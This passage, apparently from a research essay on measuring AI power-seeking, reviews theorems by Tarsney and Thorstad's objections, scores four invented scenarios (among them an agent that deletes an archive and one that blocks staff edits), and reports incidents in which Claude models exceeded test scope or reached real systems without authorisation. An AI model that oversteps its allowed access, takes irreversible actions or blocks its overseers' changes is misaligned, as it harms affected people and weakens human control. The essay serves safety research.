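Some of this conflict comes from the experiment's design. Each reward is assigned to a pair of positions, so each agent's goal depends partly on where the other agent is. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position and the agents could pass through each other, neither agent's POWER would depend on the other. The AI agent gains from trapping the human agent at least partly because its rewards depend on where the human agent is. Harris and Suo describe their evidence as anecdotal, and they report how much POWER the agents had in each position, not how often the AI agent set the trap.

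### Options that cannot be ranked

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops the assumption that goals are sums of discounted rewards. In this model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from there. Tarsney assumes that the agent has goals and maximises expected utility, and that no outcome is favoured in advance, but almost nothing else about its goals.

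If one position offers every lottery another offers and some others, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. This is close to the strict comparison Oberman starts from. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might for an agent that gains an all-purpose resource such as money, the agent is almost certain to choose the position with the larger set and would accept some risk to get it. But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so these comparisons seldom apply.

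Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. The proof compares two abilities, a veto and a boost. With ten possible outcomes, a veto lets an agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, while a boost lets an agent raise the probability of one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving each of the others at 8.3 per cent. The first two rows of the table follow from Tarsney's formulas, and the last two apply the measures' definitions to the same choice between a veto and a boost.

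| | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility if nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Expected utility if one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Empowerment | 0.152 bits | 0.133 bits |
| Average over independent, uniformly distributed goals, as in POWER | 0.545 | 0.568 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses the veto, and one that is hard to please chooses the boost. Empowerment ranks the veto higher and POWER ranks the boost higher, so each measure predicts the choice of only one of these agents.

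Capacity can fail to predict power-seeking even when one of the positions offers no choice. In another of Tarsney's examples, going up gives a fixed lottery with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Only the lower branch has a capacity above zero, yet half of all agents go up, because everyone who prefers the first outcome to the second does better by going up.

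The problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power serves every goal at least as well as anything else, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects power to be a better guide to the behaviour of an AI that could plausibly dominate the world than of one competing with many others of similar strength. A capacity measure would then forecast best in the most dangerous cases, where researchers have the fewest opportunities to test it.

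Power in this sense need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any toppings another suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when people want different things and will not give way.

### From incentive to attempt

Even a perfect ranking would describe only what helps an agent, and Thorstad argues that predicting what the agent will do from this is a much larger step than it looks. An agent may find power useful without pursuing it, as in Thorstad's bank-robbery example. The argument for catastrophe also requires that the agent permanently disempower humanity, and an agent may pursue some power without going that far. The theorems show at most that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown, which an agent could do in order to save whales.

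Thorstad also objects to counting states as a way to predict what an agent will do. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If the room at the fork still has three final states and Dreamland has nine, then 75 per cent of the ways to assign twelve different rewards send the agent to Dreamland. Empowerment is also higher in Dreamland, at 3.17 bits compared with 1.58. If the count is a reliable guide, engineers can make AI systems safe by giving them somewhere harmless to go. But a sophisticated agent might treat all of Dreamland as much the same as being switched off, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

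A defender can reasonably answer that the count should include only differences that an agent's goals are likely to depend on. But this requires some knowledge of the goals, and counting was attractive because it seemed to require none.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her is not close to having the opposite preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime but does not make this person more likely to commit one.

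Krakovna and Kramar's result is a partial reply, since it concerns goals that training could have produced, but it still counts those goals equally, which Thorstad disputes. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but answer that it may still be hard to find ones that do not reward harmful power-seeking. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) argues more simply, without counting goals, that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so a system that plans strategically in pursuit of a bad objective will have an incentive to seek power. Carlsmith allows that developers who actively try might be able to train this tendency away.

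Tarsney adds that precise probabilities matter less than they seem to, because even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to justify worry. This reply is persuasive if people are ignorant of the agent's goals. Thorstad thinks they are not, and offers as evidence that GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do with real tools.

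Thorstad seems right about what the theorems don't prove. They give a reason to expect an incentive to seek power when nothing is known about an agent's goals, and that reason weakens as we learn more about its goals. But this gap in the proof is not evidence that trained agents won't seek power.

### Four cases

The measures can also disagree about past behaviour. The four cases below use invented numbers, and their scores are worked out from the definitions, not measured in experiments. In each case, the baseline is a world in which the agent does nothing from the start.

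- **Idle access:** An agent has passwords that let it set each of ten switches on or off. It touches none of them.
- **One irreversible act:** An agent can delete the only copy of an archive or leave it alone, and it deletes the archive. Without the agent, the archive had a 1 in 1024 chance of being lost.
- **Running a service:** An agent keeps a town's water flowing and could put the network into any of 16 distinguishable states. Without the agent, the supply would have a 1 in 1024 chance of lasting the day.
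- **Blocking changes:** An agent can accept or reject whatever change the staff make to a policy document, and it always rejects. Without the agent, there was a 1 in 16 chance that the staff would leave the document as it was.

| Case | Capacity | Divergence from inaction | Goals the agent could attain | Goals people could attain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle access | 10 bits | 0 | No change | No change |
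| One irreversible act | 1 bit before, 0 after | 10 bits | Fewer | Fewer |
| Running a service | 4 bits | 10 bits | More, if a failed network would leave less to control | More |
| Blocking changes | 0.83 bits | 4 bits | No change | Fewer |

Only capacity detects the unused passwords. Someone gave them to the agent at the start, so it has them in the baseline too, and its ability to attain goals does not rise above the baseline. If the agent had acquired the passwords itself, that ability would also have risen.

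Divergence gives the same score to destroying the archive and to keeping the water running. An evaluator who used it to detect power-seeking would have to investigate every system that does an important job. The stepwise inaction baseline would remove most of these false alarms if the network could run briefly without the agent, but the score would then no longer reflect how much the town depends on the agent.

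The blocking agent is the easiest to overlook. Its capacity is less than 1 bit, because it can only choose between letting the staff's change through and stopping it. Its own prospects do not change, and comparing the document with its starting state would show no difference. The loss falls on the staff, who could have produced any version they liked and can now have only the old one.

An evaluator can't tell from any of these scores whether the agent was seeking power. The agent with the passwords may need them for tomorrow's task, and the blocking agent may be enforcing a freeze that the staff's manager ordered. The evaluator also has to know what the task required, which is the baseline that SysAdmin is meant to supply.

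### What safety assessments rely on

Published safety cases already treat capability and propensity separately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It argues separately that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. A capacity measure could support the claim about capabilities but not the claim about misalignment.

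In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed on balance that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

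This reasoning uses potential power as a limit on harm. If a system cannot do something catastrophic, its propensities matter much less. That reassurance ends if the system becomes capable of catastrophe, and Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow as a weakness of its case. A low channel capacity would not provide the same reassurance, because 1 bit is enough to cut off a city's electricity.

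A limit on an AI's capability doesn't determine how it will act within that limit, as some recent incidents show. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. If the model had the same tools and access in every run, a capacity measure based on them would give all 43 runs the same score.

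In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The evaluators were therefore wrong about the models' potential power. Calculating channel capacity could have exposed the error before the tests began, but only if the calculation used the actual connections rather than the intended design.

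### Evidence that would settle the question

To show that a measure predicts power-seeking, researchers would have to calculate it before the agent acts, then compare it with a separate judgement of whether the agent took more power than its task needed. They could calculate a divergence measure from the early part of a task and use it to forecast the rest. They would also have to vary the agent's access while keeping the model and task the same. Otherwise, a correlation might show only that developers give their most capable models both more access and harder work. The measure should also predict power-seeking better than simpler signs, such as how many permissions the agent holds or whether it has just met an obstacle.

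Such a study would have to be large, because power-seeking is rare in ordinary tasks. SysAdmin's corrected rate was about 1.4 per cent. If wider access doubled that rate, researchers would need about 1,600 tasks at each level of access to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. In total, that is more tasks than SysAdmin had across all its models.

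None of the studies described so far provides this evidence. EELMA's log-in test involved only permitted access, and SysAdmin did not measure capacity. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official procedure, which is closer to the right design, but they varied the obstacle rather than the agent's power. The theorems and the maze experiments concern idealised agents with random goals.

Records of real incidents could also test the measures, but serious cases are so rare that most alarms would be false. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, many from work unrelated to hacking, for more incidents like the four in its sealed tests. The first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and the search found no further case of similar severity. A measure that caught all four incidents and wrongly flagged only one transcript in a thousand would still have raised about 481,000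 false alarms.
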